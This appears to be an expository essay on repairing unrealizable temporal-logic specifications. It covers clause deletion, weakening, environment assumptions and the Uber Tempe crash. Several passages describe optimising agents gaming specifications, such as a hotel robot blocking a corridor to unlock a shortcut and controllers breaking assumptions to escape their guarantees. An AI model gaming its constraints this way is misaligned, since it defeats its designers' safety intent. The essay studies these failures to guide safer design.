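The author wrote the hall clause because the robot's wheels leave marks on a pale carpet. There is also a vase on a low table beside the direct route through the hall, and the night porter sleeps on a sofa there after the shift. The author was not thinking of either when writing the clause.

Then builders start closing the corridor for one day in every thirty. The assumption is now false, and on those days the delivery clause and the hall clause conflict. The author thinks that cleaning a carpet costs less than delivering parcels late, and deletes the hall clause. The author may be right about the costs.

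At ten parcels a day, 300 arrive in thirty days, and ten of them need to go through the hall. Without the hall clause, a robot that scores better for faster deliveries takes all 300 that way. The other 290 crossings are like running the pump in methane when the water is low, because the hall clause conflicted with nothing on those days. On every crossing, the robot also passes close to the vase at full speed while the porter is trying to sleep.

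The loss of the vase's protection follows from simple logic. The robot can break the vase only if it is in the hall. Combined with that fact about the building, "never in the hall" implies "never breaks the vase":

G(¬hall) and G(breaks → hall) together imply G(¬breaks)

Without the hall clause, the conclusion no longer follows. The author never wrote a clause about the vase and so never decided to delete one.

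The speed clause fails differently. It covers only the corridor, because the hall clause originally left the robot no other route to the office. Deleting the hall clause allows a route through the hall, which the unchanged speed clause does not cover.

Lifting a clause about effects removes less protection. In the switch example, the robot needs separate permission to dirty the carpet, to move each box and to open each door, so lifting the ban on dirtying the carpet leaves the boxes protected. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang and colleagues consider the case where the robot has no route that it knows to be safe. This is close to an unrealizable specification, and they use sets of bans that resemble unrealizable cores. Researchers in linear programming, whose work they build on, usually try to remove as few constraints as possible.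 Zhang and colleagues reject that aim because the robot has no right to remove a constraint by itself. It must ask the person about one feature at a time until it has a safe route or knows that none exists. If none exists, it reports that it cannot reach the goal safely.

The robot may not need to ask many questions. In a small example with two possible routes, it needs 1.7 questions on average if it asks them in the best order, compared with 2.24 if it starts with the route most likely to be safe. But the method protects only the features on the robot's list. If the list left out the vase, the hotel robot could ask about the carpet, get permission and still break the vase.

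### Why no remaining clause reports the loss

The mine pump and the hotel robot lose similar kinds of protection.

| What the deletion exposes | Mine pump without the methane clause | Hotel robot without the hall clause |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict state | The pump runs in methane when water is high. | The robot crosses the hall when the corridor is closed. |
| Other states where the clause applied | The pump runs in methane when water is low. | The robot crosses the hall when the corridor is open. |
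| Things that the clause protected without naming them | Anyone underground, since no clause mentions an explosion | The vase and the porter |
| Gaps in other clauses that the deleted clause had covered | None | The speed clause does not cover the hall. |
| Information that the controller no longer needs | The methane reading | Whether the corridor is open |

Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe weakening a system's guarantees as tolerating additional behaviours, and deleting a clause is the extreme case. Deletion adds exactly the behaviours that satisfy every remaining clause and break the deleted one. So a monitor that checks the system against the repaired specification will raise no alarm, however often the robot crosses the hall. The repaired specification also passes the realizability check, and a search for unrealizable cores finds none.

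Ordinary performance figures may even improve. The hotel's parcels arrive sooner, and the pump that never stops keeps the mine drier. Someone who had kept the old hall clause could check the robot's log against it and find 290 unnecessary crossings. The log would still not record the vase, because the specification has no variable for it. The counts of four and six would not show an explosion either, for the same reason.

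### The death in Tempe

Engineers also switch off protections in systems that are not specified in formal logic. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

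Press coverage of the board's preliminary report, such as Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, gave Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. The final report describes two decisions, made for different reasons.

One decision was to switch off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and if both systems sent a braking command, the car's brake module could not choose between them.

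The other decision concerned Uber's own system. When it detected an emergency that called for very hard or very abrupt braking, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber said it feared false alarms, which would have made the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when this second began. When the second ended, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

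Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the classification it discarded the record of her movement. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for the next second. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. Emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed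 a layer of safety without replacing all of its functions.

Disabling Volvo's system resembles deleting a clause in several ways. The two systems' braking commands could clash only when both tried to brake, but the remedy disabled Volvo's system the whole time Uber's was driving. Although the report describes Volvo's system as one for preventing rear-end crashes, the version in this car could also detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. No system still running reported the loss of this protection. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and on the night of the crash its system recorded no sensor or system failure.

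After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both try to brake. Both systems could then stay on, so the conflict had never required switching one of them off. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45.

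The comparison has limits. The radar interference was likely whenever both systems were running, not just in a rare state, so part of the conflict was as broad as the remedy. The one-second delay applied only in emergencies, which makes it more like a badly chosen exception than a deletion. No optimiser searched for behaviour that the missing protection would have prevented. Uber's system hit the woman because it misjudged where she was going and then did not brake hard, and it gained nothing from the collision. The case is evidence that switching off a protection can remove more than the conflict requires, but it offers little evidence of how often an optimiser would exploit the gap.

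Uber's engineers also knew what they had switched off, unlike whoever wrote the hotel robot's specification, and they relied on the operator to make up for it. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

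## Weakening a clause instead of deleting it

A weakened clause, unlike a deleted one, can still apply in most states. Formally, one clause is weaker than another if it allows every trace the other allows, and some more. When Georgescu and colleagues only deleted clauses, they ended up with one pump that never stopped and one that never started, so they built a second method that edits clauses instead.

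### Three edits

Most safety clauses fit the pattern G(A → B), meaning that B must hold whenever A holds. The method can weaken such a clause in three ways.

| Edit | Result | Applied to the water clause |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the condition | G(A ∧ C → B) | High water without methane requires the pump. |
| Add an alternative | G(A → B ∨ D) | High water requires the pump or an alarm. |
| Turn "now" into "eventually" | G(A → F B) | High water requires the pump now or at some later step. |

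The alarm is invented, because the mine pump's controller has only one switch. Georgescu and colleagues added the third edit while working on the bus arbiter. This edit also applies to clauses without a condition, so "the bus is never locked" becomes "the bus is unlocked again and again".

Narrowing a condition and adding an alternative can produce the same clause. For example, "high water without methane requires the pump" is logically equivalent to "high water requires the pump or methane". The two edits have different effects when the alternative is something the controller can do. If the controller may sound an alarm instead of pumping, it may do so whenever water is high, even when there is no methane and pumping would be safe, and the mine then floods. Since D can combine several conditions, a tighter clause would be "high water requires either the pump or both methane and an alarm".

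### Five combinations

The original water and methane clauses allow four combinations, none of which covers the double hazard, so any repair that changes only these clauses must add at least one. Narrowing the water clause to "high water without methane requires the pump" adds only one, with the pump off in the double hazard, whereas deleting either clause adds two. Counted as before, the narrowed version allows about 9.8 million ten-step traces (5¹⁰), compared with about a million for the original clauses and 60 million after a deletion.

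The fifth combination also leaves an optimiser no loophole to exploit outside the conflict state. Every controller that satisfies the narrowed specification still pumps out high water when there is no methane and keeps the pump off when there is methane. It can choose whether to pump only when there is neither high water nor methane, as the original specification already allowed.

The mirror-image repair keeps the water clause and narrows the methane clause, so that the pump must be off when there is methane without high water. It also adds one combination, the pump on when both hazards are present, and so allows five combinations and 9.8 million ten-step traces. This repair risks an explosion, while the other risks a flood. We can't decide between them by counting, even with a finer count, because the two are symmetric in everything that can be counted.

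### Exceptions the agent can trigger

How much an exception excuses depends on its condition. "Unless there is methane" is narrow, because the environment sets the methane reading and nothing in the specification links it to the pump. But the first edit can add any variable to the condition, including the controller's own output at the previous step. One candidate is "if water is high and the pump was already on, the pump stays on". This defeats the counter-strategy, in which both hazards arrive at the second step, after the pump has been off. The repaired specification is realizable, but the simplest way to satisfy it is never to switch the pump on, which keeps the controller inside the exception forever while the mine floods.

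The hotel robot shows how an agent can actively do the same thing. The specification's author deleted the hall clause because the corridor is closed one day in thirty, but could instead have added an exception, so that the robot is never in the hall unless the corridor is blocked.

G(¬blocked → ¬hall)

Weakening the clause works well if the builders are the only ones who ever block the corridor. Over thirty days, the robot then carries ten parcels across the hall instead of 300.

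But suppose "blocked" is true whenever the robot's sensor detects an obstacle in the corridor. A trip by the corridor takes four minutes and a trip through the hall takes one. Parking a trolley across the corridor each morning takes two minutes. Ten deliveries by the corridor take 40 minutes, while blocking it and then using the hall takes 12. A robot that scores better for speed will park the trolley every day and cross the hall 300 times, and each crossing satisfies the repaired clause. In general, if blocking the corridor costs *c* minutes and saves *s* minutes on each of *n* deliveries, it pays whenever

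n · s > c

Here that is 30 against 2. The exception has become a deletion with a small fee.

A learning agent can pick up this behaviour without planning it. If it once leaves the trolley in the way by accident, the next few deliveries score better, and training reinforces the actions that came before them.

The author can add a clause that the robot must never block the corridor, but this rules out only the ways of triggering the exception that the author thinks of. It is safer to tie the exception to something the robot cannot affect, such as a closure that the builders enter in the hotel's system. Even then, the vase and the sleeping porter are unprotected during the ten legitimate crossings, and the speed clause does not cover the hall. Weakening the clause makes the exposure rarer than deleting it would, but gives no protection when the exception applies.

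Sometimes an agent influences a condition it does not set. In the mirror-image mine pump repair, the pump is allowed to run in methane when water is high. The controller cannot set the water level, but pumping lowers it. The repaired clauses allow both a controller that waits for high water before pumping and one that pumps early, while the air is clear, although the first is likely to encounter high water and methane together more often.

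### "Eventually" without a deadline

Changing "now" to "eventually" does not always restore realizability. Suppose the water clause becomes "high water requires the pump eventually" and the methane clause is unchanged. If the environment sends both hazards forever, the pump must stay off forever, which violates the weakened water clause.

The same edit works on the methane clause because of the drainage assumption. In a double hazard, the controller pumps for two steps, the water falls, and the pump can stop. But the new clause, "methane requires the pump to be off eventually", allows far more than this. A pump that has run in methane for a year has not violated it, because the pump may still stop later. The clause rules out only a pump that runs in methane for ever, and no finite log can show that. Every ten-step trace that deleting the methane clause would allow can be continued so that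 it satisfies the weakened clause, so a monitor would have to let through the same 60 million traces as if the clause had been deleted.

An optimiser has a reason to use the delay that a weakened clause allows. Suppose the hotel's delivery clause changes from "on the day it arrives" to "eventually", and the robot is scored on battery use, with each day's use counting 1% less than the previous day's. A delivery that uses 1 unit of battery counts as 1 today, 0.37 in a hundred days, and less than 0.01 in five hundred. Waiting another day always improves the score, so there is no best day to deliver.

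The author can avoid this by adding a deadline. If the builders never close the corridor two days in a row, "by the end of the next day" resolves the conflict without opening the hall, though ten parcels are late in thirty days. In the mine, "the pump is off within two steps" is enough, because a controller that pumps only when water is high never has to run the pump for three steps in a row. A clause with a deadline is a safety clause again, so a reader can tell from a log when the system has broken it.

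### How AuRUS scores repairs

Small edits produce a great many candidate repairs, so a tool needs some way to rank them. AuRUS, the tool presented in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, uses a genetic algorithm. It starts from a hundred variants of the specification, mutates and recombines them, and keeps the ones with the highest scores. The score is a weighted sum of three parts:

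- Status is 1 for a realizable candidate, 0.5 for one that some trace satisfies but no controller can meet, and less for one that contradicts itself.
- Textual similarity compares the sub-formulas of the candidate and the original.
- Behavioural similarity compares the traces that they allow.

Textual similarity alone would be misleading, because a single added "not" can reverse a clause. If #S is the number of traces of a fixed length that satisfy the original specification S, and S′ is the candidate, behavioural similarity is

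½ · ( #(S ∧ S′) / #S + #(S ∧ S′) / #S′ )

The first fraction falls when the repair forbids something the original allowed, and the second falls when the repair allows something the original forbade. Textual similarity is calculated the same way, but with sub-formulas instead of traces. One of the best settings in the tests gave status a weight of 0.7, textual similarity 0.1 and behavioural similarity 0.2.

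Exact counting is slow, so AuRUS estimates the counts from an automaton. On ten sets of 50 formulas, estimating took two seconds per set, while exact counting took between one and two and a half hours. Both methods ranked the formulas in the same order in nine of the ten sets. AuRUS found a realizable repair in every run on 26 specifications. For the mine pump, it found 481 realizable repairs on average, compared with 31 from random edits.

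This is evidence that the search works, but not that the score picks out good repairs. The mine pump is small enough to check that by hand. The table applies the formula to the water and methane clauses alone, for traces of different lengths. AuRUS's experiments used 20 steps.

| Repair | Combinations allowed | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in either clause | 5 | 0.900 | 0.554 | 0.506 |
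| Either clause deleted | 6 | 0.833 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| Both clauses deleted | 8 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A repair that only loosens the specification keeps every original trace, so the first fraction is always 1 and the score cannot fall below one half. The second fraction shrinks exponentially with the length of the trace, so at 20 steps a careful exception scores nearly the same as a specification with no clauses.

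Textual similarity favors the worse repair. Deleting the water clause adds no new text and scores about 0.81, while adding the exception creates several new sub-formulas and scores about 0.68. With the weights above, deletion totals 0.881 and the exception 0.869. AuRUS offers the user many repairs, but a user who reads the list from the top would see the deletion first.

In one example from the AuRUS paper, the arbiter must grant nothing while a shared resource is unavailable. Two mutations replace this rule with one that forbids the arbiter from serving both processes at once. The new specification is realizable, but the arbiter may now grant access to the resource while nobody can use it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah had suggested the same replacement by hand. The AuRUS paper says that a domain expert would have to review even automatically generated repairs.

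### Is the closest repair the safest?

If repair Q allows everything that repair P allows, the worst behaviour under P cannot be worse than the worst behaviour under Q, however one measures harm. This is why adding an exception to a clause is a better bet than deleting it. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a synthesis tool might still return a good controller for Q and a poor one for P. But when each repair allows something that the other forbids, as with the flood and the explosion, which one is "closest" depends on the measure of distance, and that measure may have nothing to do with harm.

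*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for weakening clauses that cannot all be met. Signal temporal logic describes quantities that vary over time, with clauses such as "the speed stays below 1 for the first ten seconds". If no sequence of control inputs satisfies the specification, the method finds the conflicting constraints and gives each one some slack, an amount by which the system may miss the threshold. It then looks for the smallest total slack that makes the problem solvable.

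In one example, two cars approach a junction. One clause forbids both cars from being inside a box around the centre at once, and the box extends half a metre each way. This conflicts with another clause, which requires the controlled car to accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared. The smallest repair, with a total slack of 0.33, shrinks the box by moving one edge by 0.26 and another by 0.07. The alternative keeps the box and lowers the minimum acceleration to 0.68, a slack of 0.82, so that the other car can pass first. Ghosh and colleagues call this second repair suboptimal under their measure. They add that the cars do not collide under the first repair either, and that the original box was overly demanding. Even so, most people would rather relax a minimum acceleration than a safety margin.

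The ranking also depends on the units, because the total adds metres to metres per second squared. If acceleration is measured in multiples of gravity, the slack of 0.82 becomes 0.08, and keeping the box becomes the closest repair. The right remedy is to weight the clauses, which the method allows, but the designer then has to know which clauses matter most.

Relaxing a threshold can also weaken a clause at times when it could have been met. In the junction example, each edge of the box needs slack at only one moment, but the repaired clause uses the smaller box at every moment. In another example, a car that starts at rest must keep its speed at 0.5 or more from the beginning, which is impossible. One repair lowers the threshold to −0.01, so the car need never move. The other keeps the threshold and starts the clause 0.6 seconds later. Both make the problem solvable, but only the second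 limits the change to the moments when the car could not comply. When a car could not finish a lane change without a collision, the method kept the collision clause and raised the limits on acceleration from 1 to 3.5 and on speed from 1 to 1.54. This got the car across safely, but the higher limits apply indefinitely.

In *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning*, Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues (2022) use algebra to find the smallest change in behaviours, without searching over edits. Their robot must greet a customer in the same step that it detects one, but the ready-made components in its library can only greet in the next step. The repair changes the requirement to match the library. Greeting a customer one step late does no harm, but the same delay in the methane clause lets the pump run in methane for a step, and the method does not distinguish between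 the two.

### Preference by implication

Georgescu and colleagues rank one repair above another only when logical implication allows it, and they don't use numerical distance. If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, the one with stronger guarantees ranks higher because it keeps more of the original. If their guarantees are equivalent, the one with stronger assumptions ranks higher. A repair that is stronger on both counts ranks above one that is weaker on both. When neither set of guarantees implies the other, as with the flood and the explosion, the method keeps both repairs.

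This is the cautious form of "closest is safest", applied only to pairs where the claim has some basis. It also leaves a lot undecided. For example, it cannot discard "if water is high and the pump was already on, the pump stays on", because that clause sometimes requires pumping in the double hazard and the sensible exception never does. A repair under which the pump never runs would stay on the list beside the sensible one.

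The method starts with a realizable specification and a recorded run that broke one of its assumptions. It weakens the broken assumption in every way its edits allow until the recorded run fits. If some result is realizable with all the guarantees intact, the method stops editing. Otherwise it takes a losing run from the counter-strategy, weakens the guarantees until they allow that run, and checks again, exploring all branches in parallel. Finally, it discards every repair that is worse than another and combines the clauses of the rest into one specification. If that specification is unrealizable, the method deletes some of its clauses.

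They compared this with plain deletion on five small specifications, which have between three and seven yes-or-no variables.

| Case study | Guarantees after plain deletion | Guarantees after the edits | Realizable repairs found | Left after ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | weaker | unchanged | 546 | 6 |
| Lift | unchanged | unchanged | 21 | 11 |
| Mine pump | weaker in both repairs | unchanged | 3,762 | 17 |
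| Traffic light, one road | weaker | unchanged | 3 | 2 |
| Traffic lights, two roads | unchanged | unchanged | 21 | 10 |

"Unchanged" here means logically equivalent to the original guarantees. In every case, merging produced a single specification that was better than every repair made by deletion. For the lift and the two-road junction, the improvement was only in the assumptions, because deletion had already kept all the guarantees.

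The five wins out of five are weaker evidence than they appear, because the winner was decided by the same ranking that the search uses to choose its results. Nobody asked people who know the systems which repair they would want. The search is also slow enough that Georgescu and colleagues recommend using it to prepare repairs before a failure occurs.

Georgescu and colleagues present their mine pump result as a repair that avoids the choice between flood and explosion. The specification in their appendix uses the delayed version of the clauses, in which a reading determines the pump setting at the next step. It keeps the water clause and replaces the methane clause with two weaker ones. One requires the pump to be off at the next step unless both hazards are present then. The other requires the pump to be off eventually. The never-both assumption now applies only while the pump is on.

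The repair has not weakened the guarantees as a whole. Suppose both hazards are present at some step. The water clause requires the pump to be on at the next step, and the exception allows this only if both hazards are still present. The same argument applies at every later step, so the pump would have to run forever, which the "eventually" clause forbids. As before the repair, no trace in which both hazards are present at the same step can satisfy the guarantees.

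A controller still exists, because it can make the new assumption false. When both hazards arrive, it switches the pump on at once. This violates the assumption that the hazards never coincide while the pump is running, so the controller has no further obligations. It has no other way to win, because if it leaves the pump off, the environment can remove both hazards at the next step, when the water clause requires the pump to be on and the methane clause requires it to be off. So the top-ranked repair, whose guarantees are logically identical to the original ones, is realizable only because the controller may run the pump in methane.

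## Adding an assumption about the environment instead

The last mine pump repair kept every guarantee but still let the pump run in methane, because it relied on an assumption that the controller could break. Specification writers also add assumptions deliberately, leaving the guarantees unchanged and ruling out the environment behaviour that defeats the controller.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a small example, simplified from a hardware specification they found hard to analyse. A controller receives two signals, *request* and *cancel*, and can send a *grant*. Every request must lead to a grant at some later step. After any step with a cancel or a grant, the next step must have no grant. No controller can meet both guarantees, because the environment can make a request and then cancel at every step.

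Assuming that "there is never a cancel" makes the specification realizable. The clause about cancellations stays in the specification, but a controller synthesized under this assumption ignores the cancel signal. It could, for instance, grant at every second step whatever happens, and so grant right after a cancellation. Chatterjee and colleagues work through several alternatives.

| Added assumption | Realizable? | Remark |
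|---|---|---|
| There is never a cancel. | yes | The controller can ignore the signal. |
| Again and again, there is a step without a cancel. | yes | The environment must pause its cancels even if nobody has made a request. |
| After each request, counting the request's own step, there is a step without a cancel. | no | The environment can still win. |
| The same, counting from the step after the request. | yes | The environment must pause only after a request. |
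| From the step after each request, there is a step with no cancel or with a grant. | yes | The environment need not pause if the grant has already come. |

The controller in the third row fails because it sets its output before it reads the inputs of the same step. If it grants immediately after the first request, the environment makes a second request at that step, without a cancel, and then cancels for ever. If it does not grant then, the environment starts cancelling at once. Either way, the assumption holds and a request goes unanswered. Chatterjee and colleagues want the assumption to be as weak as possible, but they show that there is not always a single weakest one and conclude that "weakest" and "desirable" are both hard to define.

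### What the guarantees lose

Adding an assumption A changes each guarantee G into "if A holds, then G". This in effect gives every guarantee the same exception, including those that were not part of the conflict.

GR(1) tools use a somewhat stricter reading, called strict realizability. The controller must obey its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has obeyed its safety assumptions. After the first violation of a safety assumption, the controller no longer has to meet any guarantee.

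The original mine pump specification already contains a repair of this kind. It assumes that the two hazards never coincide, and it is unrealizable without that assumption. Its permissions can be counted in the same way as those of the other repairs, again ignoring the start conditions and the drainage assumption.

| Repair | Combinations allowed before any double hazard | At a double hazard | Afterwards | Ten-step traces allowed |
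|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in the water clause | 4 of 6 | 1 of 2 | as before | 9.8 million |
| Water clause deleted | 5 of 6 | 1 of 2 | as before | 60 million |
| Never-both assumption | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | all 8 | 537 million |

The last figure is half of all possible ten-step traces. It is so large because one double hazard leaves the pump unconstrained for the rest of the run. Even if the mine returned to normal at the next step, the controller could leave the pump off in rising water or run it in methane from then on.

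This count treats the four sensor readings as equally likely, so about 94% of the ten-step traces contain a double hazard. The assumption is a poor repair only if the hazards do coincide. In a mine where they never do, it keeps the controller to the original four combinations. The exception works equally well there, but the deletion allows a fifth combination.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, describe the same problem in a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 100th plane arrives, the specification no longer requires anything, and a synthesized controller might stop serving planes altogether. It would be better to ignore the extra plane or respond a little more slowly.

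Liveness assumptions do less damage than an assumption like "never cancel", under which a single cancellation frees the controller from both guarantees. Suppose the specification in the request example instead assumes that steps without a cancel keep occurring. However long the environment has been cancelling, it can still satisfy this assumption later, so the controller can never treat the assumption as broken and must respect the clause about cancellations at every step. If the environment does cancel forever, the requests go unanswered, but no grant follows a cancellation.

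An author who wants to protect a prohibition should therefore prefer a liveness assumption where one is enough. It can be enough when the prohibition conflicts with a duty to do something eventually, because the controller can postpone that duty. It cannot help with the mine pump, whose water and methane clauses conflict within a single step. The environment could signal both hazards at once, force the controller to violate a clause, and still satisfy any liveness assumption about the sensors afterwards.

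### Assumptions derived from a counter-strategy

Some tools propose assumptions automatically. Alur, Moarref and Topcu described the basic loop in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013). The tool computes a counter-strategy and looks for a property that all of its runs share. The negation of that property is a candidate assumption, since an environment that satisfies it can no longer follow the counter-strategy. The tool adds the candidate and checks realizability again, because the environment may have another counter-strategy.

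Without the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, every run of the counter-strategy for the mine pump contains a step with both. Negating this gives back the same assumption, which the sensor readings had just contradicted. Every run also contains a step with methane, so "there is never any methane" is another candidate. This assumption makes the specification realizable too, but the resulting controller may run the pump all the time, as if the author had deleted the methane clause. A counter-strategy can show which assumptions would be enough, but not whether they are true.

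Later methods differ in how they find candidates. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) uses Craig interpolation, which takes two contradictory formulas and extracts a reason for the contradiction in terms that both share. The resulting assumptions directly target the unrealizable cores and need no user input, which reduces the maximum number of rounds before the specification becomes realizable. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two algorithms. One works from a compact form of the counter-strategy and can suggest many repairs, but it sometimes misses a repair that exists. The other works from the specification and always finds a repair if one exists, but it suggests only one. Chatterjee and colleagues start from the graph of the game. They first remove as few environment moves as possible, which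 gives a safety assumption, and then require the environment to keep taking some of the remaining moves if it keeps getting the chance.

All of these methods work backwards from the guarantees to an environment in which a controller could meet them. Georgescu and colleagues consider this the wrong way round, because an engineer would ideally start from what the environment is like and then decide what the system can guarantee. Their method accepts an assumption only if it agrees with the recorded run that exposed the problem, so it could not return the assumption "never both" if that run contained a double hazard. This check is useful, but a single recorded run rules out few false assumptions.

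### When the controller breaks the assumption

A controller can sometimes break the assumption itself, and then it never has to meet its guarantees. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Their formal example has requests and grants, with no cancellations. The controller must grant every request at the next step:

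G(r → X g)

The two assumptions are that the environment makes requests infinitely often and that, after each request, it waits for a grant before making another. If the controller never grants anything, the environment must break one of these assumptions after its first request, either by making another request too early or by never making another. Under the plain reading ("if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold"), the controller then satisfies the specification without ever granting a request.

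Strict realizability blocks this. The guarantee is a safety clause, so the controller breaks it at a definite moment, one step after the first request. At that moment the environment has not yet made a second request, so its safety assumption still holds, the guarantee still applies, and the controller loses.

A second example, in the 2011 paper by Bloem and colleagues, shows why GR(1) synthesis uses the strict reading. The environment must keep a variable *x* on and make *x* and *y* equal again and again. The controller must always keep *y* equal to *x*, and must switch *y* off again and again. Under the plain reading, a controller can win by always setting *y* to the opposite of *x*. This breaks its own safety clause from the start, but the environment can never make the two equal. Under the strict reading the specification is unrealizable, and Bloem and colleagues argue that whoever wrote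 it would want to know this.

The protection disappears if the guarantee is a liveness clause. Change "grant at the next step" to "grant eventually":

G(r → F g)

The controller that never grants wins again, even under the strict reading. It now cannot be said to have broken its guarantee at any moment, because the grant may still come. The environment must still either repeat a request too early or stop making requests. Changing "now" to "eventually" is a usual way to weaken a clause, but it can also let a controller sabotage an assumption that it could not sabotage before.

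### Four aims for a controller

The 2014 paper by Bloem and colleagues argues that correctness relative to the assumptions is too little to ask of a controller. It sets out four aims:

- "Be Correct": meet the guarantees whenever the environment meets the assumptions.
- "Don't be Lazy": meet the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail.
- "Never Give Up": if no controller can enforce the guarantees against every environment behaviour, still meet them whenever the actual behaviour allows it.
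- "Cooperate": where possible, allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

The flight control system illustrates both middle aims. A controller that isn't lazy keeps serving planes after the limit is passed, perhaps more slowly. A controller that never gives up recognizes that it can handle far more than 100 planes unless they all signal an emergency at once, which is possible but unlikely.

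The paper expresses the differences as scores for the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard synthesis | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| hold | broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| fail | met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| fail | broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Standard synthesis treats three of the outcomes as equally good, so a controller that forces an assumption to fail scores as well as one that meets the guarantees. The error-resilient scores are higher when the controller meets the guarantees, whether or not the assumptions hold. Only the cooperative scores rank forcing an assumption to fail as the worst outcome, below missing the guarantees when the assumptions hold.

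Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found that none met all four aims. Plain implication meets only the first. Strict realizability also partly avoids laziness, because the controller must satisfy its safety guarantees until a safety assumption fails.

### Three repairs of the bus arbiter

The bus arbiter example in Georgescu and colleagues shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Two devices can request a shared bus, and a third party can lock it. The arbiter must eventually grant each device's requests, never grant both devices at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked (the lock clause). The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked, but in a recorded run the bus is locked at the first step, so the specification needs a repair.

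The first repair drops both the assumption and the lock clause, so the controller can ignore the lock. Buckworth and co-workers' method and Georgescu and colleagues' deletion procedure both produced this repair.

The second repair keeps all the guarantees and replaces the assumption with a weaker one: whenever the arbiter grants access, the bus is unlocked.

G((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a)

Here *a* means that the bus is unlocked, and g₁ and g₂ are the two grants. Georgescu and colleagues describe this specification as realizable without weakening any guarantee, but a derivation from their definitions gives a different result.

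The lock clause, G(¬a → (¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂)), forbids any grant while the bus is locked. The new assumption is its contrapositive, so the two are logically equivalent, and any trace that violates one violates the other at the same step.

Consider a controller that never grants on a locked bus. It satisfies the lock clause, so the assumption holds whatever the environment does. If the environment makes a request and keeps the bus locked for ever, the request is never granted although every assumption holds, and the controller loses. Any winning controller must therefore grant on a locked bus in some runs. When the bus stays locked for ever, it must do this after some finite number of steps. It cannot distinguish a permanent lock from one that is about to end, so it would also grant during a lock that was going to clear at the next step.

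Whether such a controller counts as winning depends on how strict realizability is defined. The controller must obey its safety guarantees if the environment has obeyed its safety assumptions so far, but definitions differ on whether "so far" includes the current step.

| "So far" covers | At the first grant on a locked bus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| earlier steps only | The assumption held at every earlier step, so the lock clause still applies and the controller breaks it. | unrealizable |
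| earlier steps and the current one | The grant breaks the assumption at the same step, so the lock clause no longer applies. | realizable, but only by granting on a locked bus |

Georgescu and colleagues define "so far" as covering earlier steps only, which makes their repair unrealizable. The 2011 paper by Bloem and colleagues, which Georgescu and colleagues cite for strict realizability, includes the current step, as does *Spectra*, the language in which they encoded the arbiter. Under that definition, and under the plain implication, the repair is realizable only because the controller may do what the lock clause forbids. A tool could still return either verdict, depending on how it turns the clauses into rules for each player's moves. If it applies the lock clause to a grant as the controller chooses it, the controller cannot legally grant on a locked bus, and the verdict is "unrealizable".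 Under either definition of "so far", no controller can both serve every request and respect the lock.

The third repair adds the assumption GF a, which says that the bus is unlocked infinitely often. Under this assumption, a controller can meet every guarantee by waiting for unlocked steps and serving the two devices in turn. The controller cannot break the assumption, because only the environment sets the lock. If the bus stays locked forever, waiting requests go unanswered, but the lock clause still holds. This is the best of the three repairs, although, like any clause with "eventually", it doesn't limit how long a device may have to wait.

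Georgescu and colleagues' search found this assumption, but its final repair adds another, that the bus is locked only at steps when neither device makes a request and the arbiter grants nothing. This is because the search is designed to choose stronger assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues admit that this seems to contradict the usual idea that a robust system should work under the weakest assumptions possible. They argue that a search that generalises too freely from one observation may choose an assumption that the next observation contradicts, and may then have to weaken the guarantees.

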